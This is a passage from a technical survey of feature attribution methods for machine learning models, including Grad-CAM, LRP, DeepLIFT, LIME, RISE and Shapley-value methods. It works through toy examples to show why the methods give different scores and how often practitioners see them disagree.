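It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

For the network VGG-16, the result is a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which the method stretches over the image. When used to draw boxes around objects in a localization test, Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5 per cent, against 61.1 per cent for saliency maps. To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the stretched grid by the guided backpropagation map. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, object that this combination neglects negative evidence because guided backpropagation does.

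A Grad-CAM map depends on the chosen layer, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers separate the classes much less well. Grad-CAM maps can also differ between two networks that compute the same function, because the networks can compute it through different feature maps.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the model's output as relevance and distributes it backward, layer by layer, to the input. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defines LRP by the constraint that total relevance should stay the same from one layer to the next. Many rules meet this constraint at least approximately, so LRP is a family of methods.

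The best-known member is the ε-rule. Unit i contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j in the next layer, and zⱼ is the sum of all these contributions plus j's bias. Unit j then hands back its relevance Rⱼ in proportion:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ))

The small number ε prevents division by zero. In network A, the output unit has relevance 1 and receives 3 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and −1 from the bias, which total 1. So x₁ scores 3, x₂ scores −1, and the remaining −1 goes to the bias.

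Another LRP rule, the αβ-rule, divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions. The user controls how much negative evidence counts by setting the weights α and β, which add up to 1. Bach and colleagues stress that LRP needs no derivatives, so it also works for discontinuous classifiers.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the input with a baseline, as integrated gradients does. It runs both through the network and records how much each unit's value changes. Under its Rescale rule, a ReLU or similar unit with input z and output y gets the multiplier

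m = (y − y′) / (z − z′)

where y′ and z′ are the values at the baseline. A linear connection has its weight as its multiplier. The method multiplies these numbers along each route from the output back to a feature, adds up the routes, and multiplies the total by the feature's change.

In network A, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is ½. The scores are 3 × ½ = 1.5 and −1 × ½ = −0.5, which add up to 1, the rise in the output.

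DeepLIFT handles saturation because it uses the change in a unit's activation from its baseline value, which can be large even where the unit's slope is zero. It also avoids sudden jumps in the scores. For ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input jumps from 0 to just over 10 as x passes 10, while the DeepLIFT score with a zero baseline rises gradually from 0.

A second rule, RevealCancel, treats increases and decreases separately to approximate Shapley values more closely. Integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree on the earlier example, min(x₁, x₂). On that function, the Rescale rule gives the same scores as integrated gradients, and RevealCancel gives the same scores as Shapley values.

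### Why identical functions can get different scores

Network B computes

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

It has the same output as network A for every input, because both formulas subtract 1 from x₁ when x₁ is at least 1, and both outputs are 0 when x₁ is below 1. The table shows the scores at (3, 1).

| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Gradient times input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
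| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| LRP, ε-rule, biases in zⱼ | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| LRP, ε-rule, biases left out | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance on this pair of networks, and so does LRP if its denominators leave out the biases. Guided backpropagation gives both networks the same scores, but it violates invariance on other pairs. For example, if a network computes ReLU(x) as 2 × ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), guided backpropagation drops the negative part and doubles the score for a positive x.

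Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but not in general for finite differences. They write this as an inequality between ratios of differences. With a single intermediate quantity, however, the ratios cancel and the two sides are equal, so the failure arises where several signals combine.

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give x₁ different scores in Network B. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the ReLU around x₁ − 1 is active for the last two thirds and the outer ReLU for the last half. Both are active for half of the line, so the average slope with respect to x₁ is ½ and integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 3 × ½ = 1.5. DeepLIFT uses only the two ends of the line and treats each unit separately. Its multiplier is ⅔ for the inner ReLU, whose output rises by 2 while x₁ rises by 3, and 1 for the outer ReLU, whose input and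 output both rise from 0 to 1. The product is ⅔, so x₁ gets a score of 3 × ⅔ = 2. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. The scores can differ because a product of averages need not equal the average of the products.

DeepLIFT needs one backward pass once it has recorded the units' values, and it often approximates integrated gradients closely. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods' scores correlated very highly on most of the image and text networks they tried. They advise against DeepLIFT's Rescale rule in networks that multiply signals together, such as recurrent networks with gates, because the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

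### When the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP's ε-rule and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule amount to ordinary backpropagation with a different "slope" at each activation function φ. The gradient uses φ′(z), LRP uses φ(z)/z, and DeepLIFT uses (φ(z) − φ(z′))/(z − z′). Several equivalences follow:

- The ε-rule equals gradient times input if every activation function is a ReLU, the denominators include the biases and ε is negligible. For a ReLU, φ(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, exactly like the slope.
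- The ε-rule equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and φ(0) = 0.
- In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so the slopes stay constant along the line from zero to the input. Gradient times input, the ε-rule, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients then all agree, given a zero baseline.

Sarpong and Commey state the first equivalence only for networks without biases, but the proof in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) allows biases as long as the calculation includes them. The equivalence means that the ε-rule has the same problem with saturation as gradient times input on such networks.

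The ε-rule can fail badly with other activation functions. The sigmoid equals ½ at zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio φ(z)/z is about 50, while the true slope is about ¼. Ancona and colleagues found that the rule then concentrates relevance on a few features and produces no meaningful map.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that SmoothGrad approaches the plain gradient as the noise shrinks, and that integrated gradients approaches gradient times input when it averages gradients only at points close to the input.

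### Relevance rules for transformers

Many recent papers adapt LRP to transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted sum of "value" vectors from other tokens. The layer also computes the weights from the input, by multiplying "query" and "key" vectors and applying the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and their sum 1. It therefore multiplies weights and value vectors that both depend on the input, and the ε-rule does not cover this case. Layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector by its own mean and variance, causes a similar difficulty.

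*Playing the network backward* (2026) describes two solutions. The first, used by conservative propagation (CP-LRP, 2022) and DAVE (2026), treats the attention weights and normalization statistics as constants and sends relevance only through the values. The second, used by AttnLRP (2024), also sends relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys. When two quantities are multiplied, AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between them.

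The halving rule makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. A network that computes (2 × 3) × 4 gives the three factors scores of 6, 6 and 12, while one that computes 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. The same thing happened in a small attention network without softmax, trained on handwritten digits. Reordering its multiplications left the function unchanged, but AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, compared with 1 for integrated gradients.

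You and colleagues also compared several methods' scores on BERT, an older language model, with the change in output when they masked one token at a time. On sentences from film reviews, the correlation with this change was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On longer reviews, the two relevance methods were about equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Masking single tokens is an imperfect test, because removing one of two words that convey the same thing may barely change the output. When they instead removed many tokens in order of their scores, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on the sentences and worse on the longer reviews.

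Other papers fill gaps in LRP's rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations applied LRP only inside the attention blocks and skipped the layers between them. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) found that existing rules ignored positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents word order, and so lost relevance during the backward pass. The paper treats each input as a pair of token and position, and adds rules for the common types of positional encoding.

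Researchers now use these rules in other tools. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes relevance for forecasting models in one backward pass, as the input times a modified gradient. It then averages the absolute values over many inputs to rank the variables. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules while a model is running to reduce false statements. *RelP* (2025) uses similar rules to score a model's internal components.

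## Methods that remove or change parts of the input

We can also test whether a feature matters by removing it and seeing how the output changes. This doesn't require gradients or access to the model's internals, so it works for decision trees and for models that users can reach only through a company's interface. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing methods share this idea but differ in how they remove features, which output they measure, and how they summarize the changes.

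Most models need a value for every feature, so removing a feature usually means replacing its value. Each method has a rule for which features to remove and what values to replace them with. It then runs the model on the changed inputs and computes scores from the outputs.

### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion removes one part of the input at a time. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* slid a gray square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made that probability drop sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". The user has to choose the size of the square, and Selvaraju and colleagues, who tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels, found that 35 gave a good balance between sharp and smooth maps. Moving a 64-pixel square 8 pixels at a time across a 224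 × 224 image takes 21 × 21 = 441 runs of the model, one for each position.

Occlusion, like the test that masked single tokens, can miss features when any one of them is enough to produce the output. If f = max(x₁, x₂) and both features are 1, replacing either one with 0 leaves the output at 1, so both score 0. If f = x₁ × x₂ and both features are 1, replacing either one with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both score 1 and the scores add up to twice the change from replacing both.

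RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hides many parts at once. To make a mask, it sets each cell of a 7-by-7 grid to 0 or 1 at random, enlarges the grid to the size of the image with smooth transitions, and shifts it by a random amount. It then multiplies the image by the mask, which darkens the hidden areas, and records the class probability. After N masks, pixel i gets the score

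Sᵢ = (1 / (N × average mask value)) × Σₖ f(masked image k) × (value of mask k at pixel i)

A pixel's score is roughly the average probability when that pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. They used coarse masks because hiding pixels independently can change the output erratically and would require many more samples. An irrelevant pixel scores about the same as the average over all masks rather than zero, so only differences within a map are meaningful.

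In one photograph of sheep, a network also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspected that the training data contained few black sheep, but the map can't show whether this was true.

### LIME

LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered inputs and uses its coefficients as scores. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default procedure for images:

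1. Split the image into segments, which are patches of similar color.
2. Make 1,000 copies. In each copy, switch every segment off with probability ½ by filling it with its own average color.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Fit a linear model g(z) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ is 1 if segment j is visible and 0 if not.
5. Highlight the segments with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

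The fit minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors, plus a small penalty on large coefficients:

Σₖ πₖ × (f(copy k) − g(zₖ))²

The weight πₖ is meant to keep the explanation local by giving more influence to copies that resemble the original:

πₖ = exp(−D² / (2ν²)), where D = 1 − √(share of segments visible)

The kernel width ν is 0.25 by default, which gives a copy with 90 per cent of its segments visible a weight of 0.98, one with half of them 0.50, and one with a quarter 0.14. But each segment is shown or hidden with equal probability, so a copy of an image with 72 segments will rarely have more than 62 per cent of them visible. With these defaults, LIME's "local" explanation therefore comes mostly from images that lack about half their content.

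Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of copies grows. If the kernel is very wide, a segment's coefficient approaches the average output when the segment is visible minus the average output when it is hidden. Given the same masks, this difference ranks segments in the same order as RISE.

They also studied a detector that outputs 1 only if every part of a shape is visible. If the shape covers four segments, each gets a coefficient of about ⅛. These add up to only ½, although hiding any one of the four lowers the output from 1 to 0, so LIME lacks completeness. LIME can also give a patch of clear sky a coefficient near zero even if the model relies on it, because replacing the patch with its average color hardly changes it. Something similar happens to black pixels when the baseline is black.

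For text, LIME's features are words. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent test accuracy. For one post, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The test accuracy did not reveal that the classifier relied on such words.

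LIME can describe a model only in terms of the features that LIME switches on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of image segments can explain that decision, because the tone is a property of the whole image.

### The Shapley value

How much the output changes when we add a feature can depend on which other features are already present. Lloyd Shapley addressed the same problem in 1953 for games in which players earn a joint payoff. He credited each player with the amount they add to the payoff when players join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders.

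For a model, the features are the players, and we need a value function v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × (v(S with i) − v(S))

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction in brackets is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

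For the refused applicant, with the average of all applicants as the baseline, card use contributed 1.00 to the score, late payments 0.72 and postcode 0.40. If the lender's model added another 0.60 when heavy card use and a late payment occurred together, the order of these two features would matter, because whichever came second would bring in the extra 0.60.

| Order | Card use | Late payments | Postcode |
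|---|---|---|---|
| Card, late, postcode | 1.00 | 1.32 | 0.40 |
| Card, postcode, late | 1.00 | 1.32 | 0.40 |
| Late, card, postcode | 1.60 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Late, postcode, card | 1.60 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Postcode, card, late | 1.00 | 1.32 | 0.40 |
| Postcode, late, card | 1.60 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Average | 1.30 | 1.02 | 0.40 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 2.72, the full gap in score, and split the extra 0.60 equally.

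*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which computes Shapley values using the model's average output given the known features as the value function. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the output, missing features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that researchers use several value functions, with very different results. Because the proof takes the value function as given, it does not determine which of these scores to use.

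### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee also showed that a weighted regression like LIME's yields exact Shapley values if it has no penalty on the coefficients and uses a particular weight for each set of features:

weight of S = (d − 1) / [(number of sets of size |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must match the model's output exactly in those two cases. This method is called KernelSHAP.

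In the lender's example, the other six sets all have weight ⅓. The regression therefore finds the three scores that add up to 2.72 and fit the six outputs with the smallest total squared error. The Shapley values 1.30, 1.02 and 0.40 match two of these outputs exactly and miss the other four by 0.30 each, for a total squared error of 0.36. Moving 0.10 from late payments to card use raises the error to 0.40, and any other change that keeps the total at 2.72 also raises it.

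With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a set of one or nine features a weight of 0.1 and a set of five a weight of about 0.0014. It gives the most weight to sets that are nearly empty or nearly full, while LIME's kernel favors only nearly full ones. Han and colleagues prove that LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion can all be seen as fitting a linear model to the outputs for masked inputs. The three methods differ only in how often each mask occurs.

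### Reducing the cost

An exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2ᵈ sets of features. That is 8 sets for three features, about a million for 20, and 6 × 10²³ for the 79 columns in Lin and Wang's credit card study. If v(S) is an average over 100 records, the model must run 100 times for each set.

Sampling makes the calculation feasible. With 20 features, 100 random orders take about 2,000 evaluations of v instead of a million. KernelSHAP samples sets and estimates all the scores together, and Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer evaluations than sampling random orders for similar accuracy. Both methods give approximate scores that vary from one run to the next.

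The structure of some models makes sampling unnecessary. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, as in the lender's original table. In a decision tree, whether an input reaches a leaf depends only on the features tested along the way. If there are six of these, 2⁶ = 64 sets are enough to compute that leaf's contribution, however many columns the data has. Shapley values are linear in the model, so an algorithm can then add the contributions across leaves and trees. TreeSHAP uses the structure of trees to compute the values efficiently.

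### What "absent" means

The value function has to specify what happens to absent features. There are three common choices:

- Fixed replacement: set them to their values in a single baseline.
- Marginal: draw them from the data without regard to the features that are present, and average the outputs.
- Conditional: draw them from the data given the values of the features that are present, and average the outputs.

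*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the last two on a model that uses only one of two identical features. The model is f = x₁, and x₂ is always a copy of x₁. Both are 0 in half of the data and 1 in the other half. The table shows the calculation for the input (1, 1), along with a fixed baseline of (0, 0).

| | Fixed | Marginal | Conditional |
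|---|---|---|---|
| v(neither) | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| v(x₁ only) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v(x₂ only) | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x₁ | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| Score of x₂ | 0 | 0 | ¼ |

The marginal and conditional versions differ only in the row for x₂ alone. In the marginal version, knowing x₂ doesn't change our estimate of the output, because we draw x₁ from all the data. In the conditional version, we know x₁ must also be 1, so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

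Conditional and marginal scores can differ even when x₂ is an imperfect copy of x₁. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values (2023)* considers a case in which x₂ matches x₁ only with some probability. If they match 90 per cent of the time, the conditional scores are 0.3 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂, while the marginal scores remain ½ and 0. The conditional and marginal scores agree if the features are independent.

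Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but usually computed the marginal one, as an approximation that assumes independent features. The name TreeSHAP is also used for both versions. Covert and colleagues describe a TreeSHAP that roughly approximates the conditional version. When a tree splits on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how much of the data went each way. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition (2022)* describes TreeSHAP as using the marginal version. A reader of a SHAP chart therefore needs to know which value function produced it.

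### The case for each version

Janzing and colleagues argue that Lundberg and Lee's approximation is itself the right definition. A model's inputs cause its output, and we want to know what would happen to the output if we set some of the inputs ourselves. Setting x₂ to 1 in the computer does not change x₁, even if the two are closely related in the world. Janzing and colleagues therefore advise against trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

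Sundararajan and Najmi applied the conditional version to a linear model of diabetes that used three of ten features, and it gave nonzero scores to the other seven as well. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that the model uses a forbidden feature.

Defenders of the conditional version see this as an advantage. If a lender leaves race out of its model but includes postcode, race can still affect who gets a loan. The marginal score for race is zero, but the conditional score can reveal the connection. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures (2020)* relates this view to redlining, in which lenders used neighborhood as a proxy for race. Covert and colleagues argue on more theoretical grounds that if v(S) is meant to be the model's prediction when we know only the features in S, the conditional average is the only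 choice consistent with the rules of probability.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right version depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on loans from the site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by each kind of score. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, starting from the top of each ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because the marginal score in a linear model is exactly the change in the model's output when a feature is set to its average.

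Their second test measured how well the scores identified the genes that affect a drug response, rather than the genes a model uses. Using gene measurements from leukemia patients, they simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal scores did because they spread credit across these groups. But marginal scores worked about as well with a different linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours.

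The marginal version seems the better default for explaining why a model produced an output. It never attributes an output to a feature the model does not use, so it fits the CFPB's rule on stated reasons. The conditional version describes the model and the population together. That can help detect proxies, although Chen and colleagues note that checking correlations directly would also reveal them.

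The conditional version is also harder to compute, because nobody knows the true conditional distribution. Suppose we estimate it from training records that match the known features, and no other record shares any value with the input. Knowing any one feature then singles out the input, so the first feature added gets all the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi show that all features then get the same score, whatever the model does. Counting near matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* instead estimates the distribution with networks pretrained for tabular data.

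### Inputs the model never saw in training

The marginal version has its own problem, because it combines values that may never occur together. In the example above, it runs the model on (0, 1), although x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. This does no harm when f = x₁. But consider g = 6x₁ − 5x₂, which gives the same output as f on all real data. The marginal scores for g at (1, 1) are 3 and −2.5, while the conditional scores are ¼ and ¼ for both models. The large marginal scores describe a real difference between f and g, but that difference would affect an applicant or patient only if x₂ stopped being a copy of x₁.

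Masked images raise the same problem, since the output may drop because the image is damaged rather than because the hidden part mattered. A mask can also create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of an image on a plain background for a balloon.

Researchers have tried several ways to fill in masked parts of an input so that it looks more natural. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but Covert and colleagues note that large objects such as mountains remain recognizable. A generative model can produce a plausible replacement, but the scores then also depend on what it produces. People who can train the model can also hide features at random as it trains, so that it learns to treat a blank as missing information. This does not fix explanations of a model that was already trained without it.

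### Language models

For a language model, the features can be the words or passages of a prompt, and the output can be the log probability of the model's original answer. Removing words may leave an ungrammatical prompt, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, too many to test. The theory is also less settled than for tabular data. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models (2025)* reports that there is no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text, and that existing methods are limited to tasks with fixed formats or known answers.

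*TokenShapley (2025)* uses a nearest-neighbor search to find which words in the context support a response. It computes exact Shapley values for this search, without deletion or random sampling. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows (2026)*, the method measures the distance between the model's internal vector for each response token and the vector for every context token. It then computes each context token's Shapley value in the search and adds up the positive values within each passage.

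TokenShapley never removes a passage, so it cannot show what the model would have written without that passage. The 2026 paper extends the method to separate passages the model used from those it did not need because it could already answer from its training. With k passages, the extended method counts a passage as used if its share of the total score is at least 1/k. Unless all the scores are zero, the highest-scoring passage meets this threshold, so the rule counts at least one passage as used even when the model answered entirely from what it learned in training.

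## Why attribution methods disagree

Suppose a chemical reaction uses up equal amounts of two ingredients, A and B. Mixing x₁ moles of A with x₂ moles of B makes f = min(x₁, x₂) moles of product, so 1 mole of A and 3 moles of B make 1 mole. Integrated gradients and Shapley values gave different scores for this function earlier. The table shows the scores from four methods for the input (1, 3) with two baselines.

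| Method | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0, 2) | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Extra product per extra mole of an ingredient |
| Integrated gradients | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Product gained from an ingredient while both amounts rise together |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | 1, 0 | Product gained when an ingredient goes in, averaged over both orders |
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | Product lost when an ingredient returns to its baseline amount |

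The baseline (0, 0) is an empty flask. Adding a little more A to the full mixture would make more product, but adding more B would not, because B is already in excess, so the gradient is 1 for A and 0 for B. Integrated gradients corresponds to pouring in both ingredients at steady rates, with B going in three times as fast. A is scarcer throughout, so it gets all the credit. Shapley values correspond to pouring in all of one ingredient and then all of the other. Product forms only when the second ingredient goes in, so averaging over the two orders gives each ingredient ½. Occlusion takes one ingredient out of the full mixture. Removing either one eliminates the whole mole of product, so both score 1.

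The gradient and integrated gradients give the same numbers only because the mixture contains 1 mole of A. With 2 moles, the gradient would still be 1 and 0, but integrated gradients would give 2 and 0.

With the baseline (0, 2), the flask already holds 2 moles of B, and the scores measure what one more mole of each ingredient adds. All four methods now agree because B is in excess at every point they use, so f equals the linear function x₁ there. With the empty flask as the baseline, Shapley values and occlusion also depend on mixtures that contain no B, where f no longer equals x₁.

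### How often explanations conflict in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured disagreement on real data and asked practitioners how they deal with it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists from three US companies in technology and finance. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers recruited the interviewees through groups and mailing lists on explainable machine learning, so the figures describe people who already use these methods regularly.

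All but one of the practitioners interviewed thought that scores were not comparable across methods. They judged disagreement instead by which features came top, usually the first five to ten, and by the order and signs of those features. One participant recalled two explanations of a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one and against it in the other.

Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Suppose one method explains the lender's refusal with the scores 0.9 for card use, 0.6 for late payments, 0.3 for postcode and −0.1 for income. Another gives 0.5, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.1. Ranking features by the size of their scores, regardless of sign, and taking the top three where a measure needs a cutoff, we get:

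| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both lists contain | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both contain with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both contain at the same rank | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both contain with the same sign and rank | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings of chosen features | 0.80 |
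| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features that both rank in the same order | 0.83 |

The same two explanations can thus look identical or mostly different, depending on the measure.

The researchers compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They used four datasets:

- COMPAS: seven features of 4,937 criminal defendants, with the risk category that a commercial tool assigned them.
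- German Credit: 20 features of 1,000 loan applicants.
- AG News: 127,600 sentences from news articles on four topics.
- ImageNet: photographs of objects, from which a network had learned 1,000 categories. The test images came from another collection, with objects already outlined.

They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on each of the two tables. The gradient methods applied only to the logistic regression and the neural network. For text they trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, and for images they used a ready-made network, ResNet-18. For methods that rely on sampling, they generally increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so sampling error probably explains little of what they found.

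On the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was higher than most other measures, partly because any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, and two random lists share 71 per cent on average. Disagreement tended to be stronger for German Credit than for COMPAS, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

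For the news sentences, the researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of these words. The gradient and gradient-times-input methods shared 61 per cent of their top words, compared with about 25 per cent for random lists.

On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both scored the same segments, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Other pairs of gradient methods also showed little agreement at the pixel level.

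On tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This held even for logistic regression, where attribution methods have little room for error because the log odds are a linear function of the features.

The four-weight credit model shows how this can happen. Postcode ranks last by slope but second by slope times value, and both rankings are correct. If the lender recorded card use as 90 instead of 0.9, the slope for card use would fall from 2 to 0.02, moving it from first to last in the slope ranking, but its slope times value would stay at 1.8. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses simulations to study the effects of such scaling and of different ways to encode categories as numbers.

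### How practitioners choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to another 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each pair explained the COMPAS network's output for one defendant. In 68 per cent of their answers, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers hand-picked the cases, so this figure is not an estimate of how often explanations disagree in general. They describe the cases in the main text as showing various levels of agreement, but in an appendix as those where each pair of methods agreed most.

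Participants who saw a disagreement had to say which explanation they would rely on. In 38 per cent of cases they said it depends. When they chose one, it was often KernelSHAP. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory, such as the axioms behind integrated gradients, or how recent the method was. In another third, they said one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23 per cent they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

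Practitioners who choose by intuition favor plausible explanations over faithful ones. If the model relies on something unexpected, they will tend to reject the explanation that reveals it. General reasons for preferring a method are little better, because they don't depend on what the user wants to know about the defendant.

The researchers also asked 19 practitioners about their everyday work, and 14 had encountered disagreements between methods. Seven of those 14 settled them with personal rules, such as using a favorite method or one with a well-documented software package. Five had no way to settle them, and two would measure how faithful each explanation was. The paper's headline figure, that 86 per cent use ad hoc rules or don't know what to do, is therefore based on 12 of 14 people.

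### Eight methods as linear fits

Han and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why methods disagree. They treat an explanation as a simple model g that imitates f around the input x. Finding g requires a rule for generating changed versions of x, called the neighborhood, and a loss that measures how badly g imitates f on those versions. The explanation is the linear model with the smallest average loss, and its weights are the scores.

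Some methods use the squared difference between the outputs of f and g as the loss. Others use what Han and colleagues call gradient matching, where the loss is the squared distance between the slopes of f and g.

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline is an example of gradient matching. The changed inputs are αx, copies of the input shrunk by a factor α drawn evenly between 0 and 1. If we treat α as a separate dial for each feature, with all dials set to the same value, the slope of f with respect to feature i's dial is

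xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ (αx)

This slope varies with α, but g is linear and has only one slope wᵢ for each dial. The constant with the smallest average squared distance from a varying quantity is its mean. So the best wᵢ is xᵢ times the average slope of f along the line from zero to x, which is the formula for integrated gradients.

The same argument gives SmoothGrad if we add random noise to x instead of shrinking it. The full list also includes C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. Here, every method that scales or removes features uses a zero baseline.

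| Method | Neighborhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus normally distributed noise | Squared error in outputs |
| SmoothGrad | x plus normally distributed noise | Gradient matching |
| Gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | x times a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | x times a factor that approaches 1 | Gradient matching |
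| LIME | x with random features removed, weighted by LIME's kernel | Squared error in outputs |
| KernelSHAP | The same, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared error in outputs |
| Occlusion | x with one feature removed at a time | Squared error in the drop in output |

On this account, methods disagree because they fit f at different points or measure the error differently. For the reaction, the gradient uses mixtures close to (1, 3), and integrated gradients uses mixtures on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). f equals x₁ on both sets of mixtures, so both methods fit it perfectly with the weights 1 and 0.

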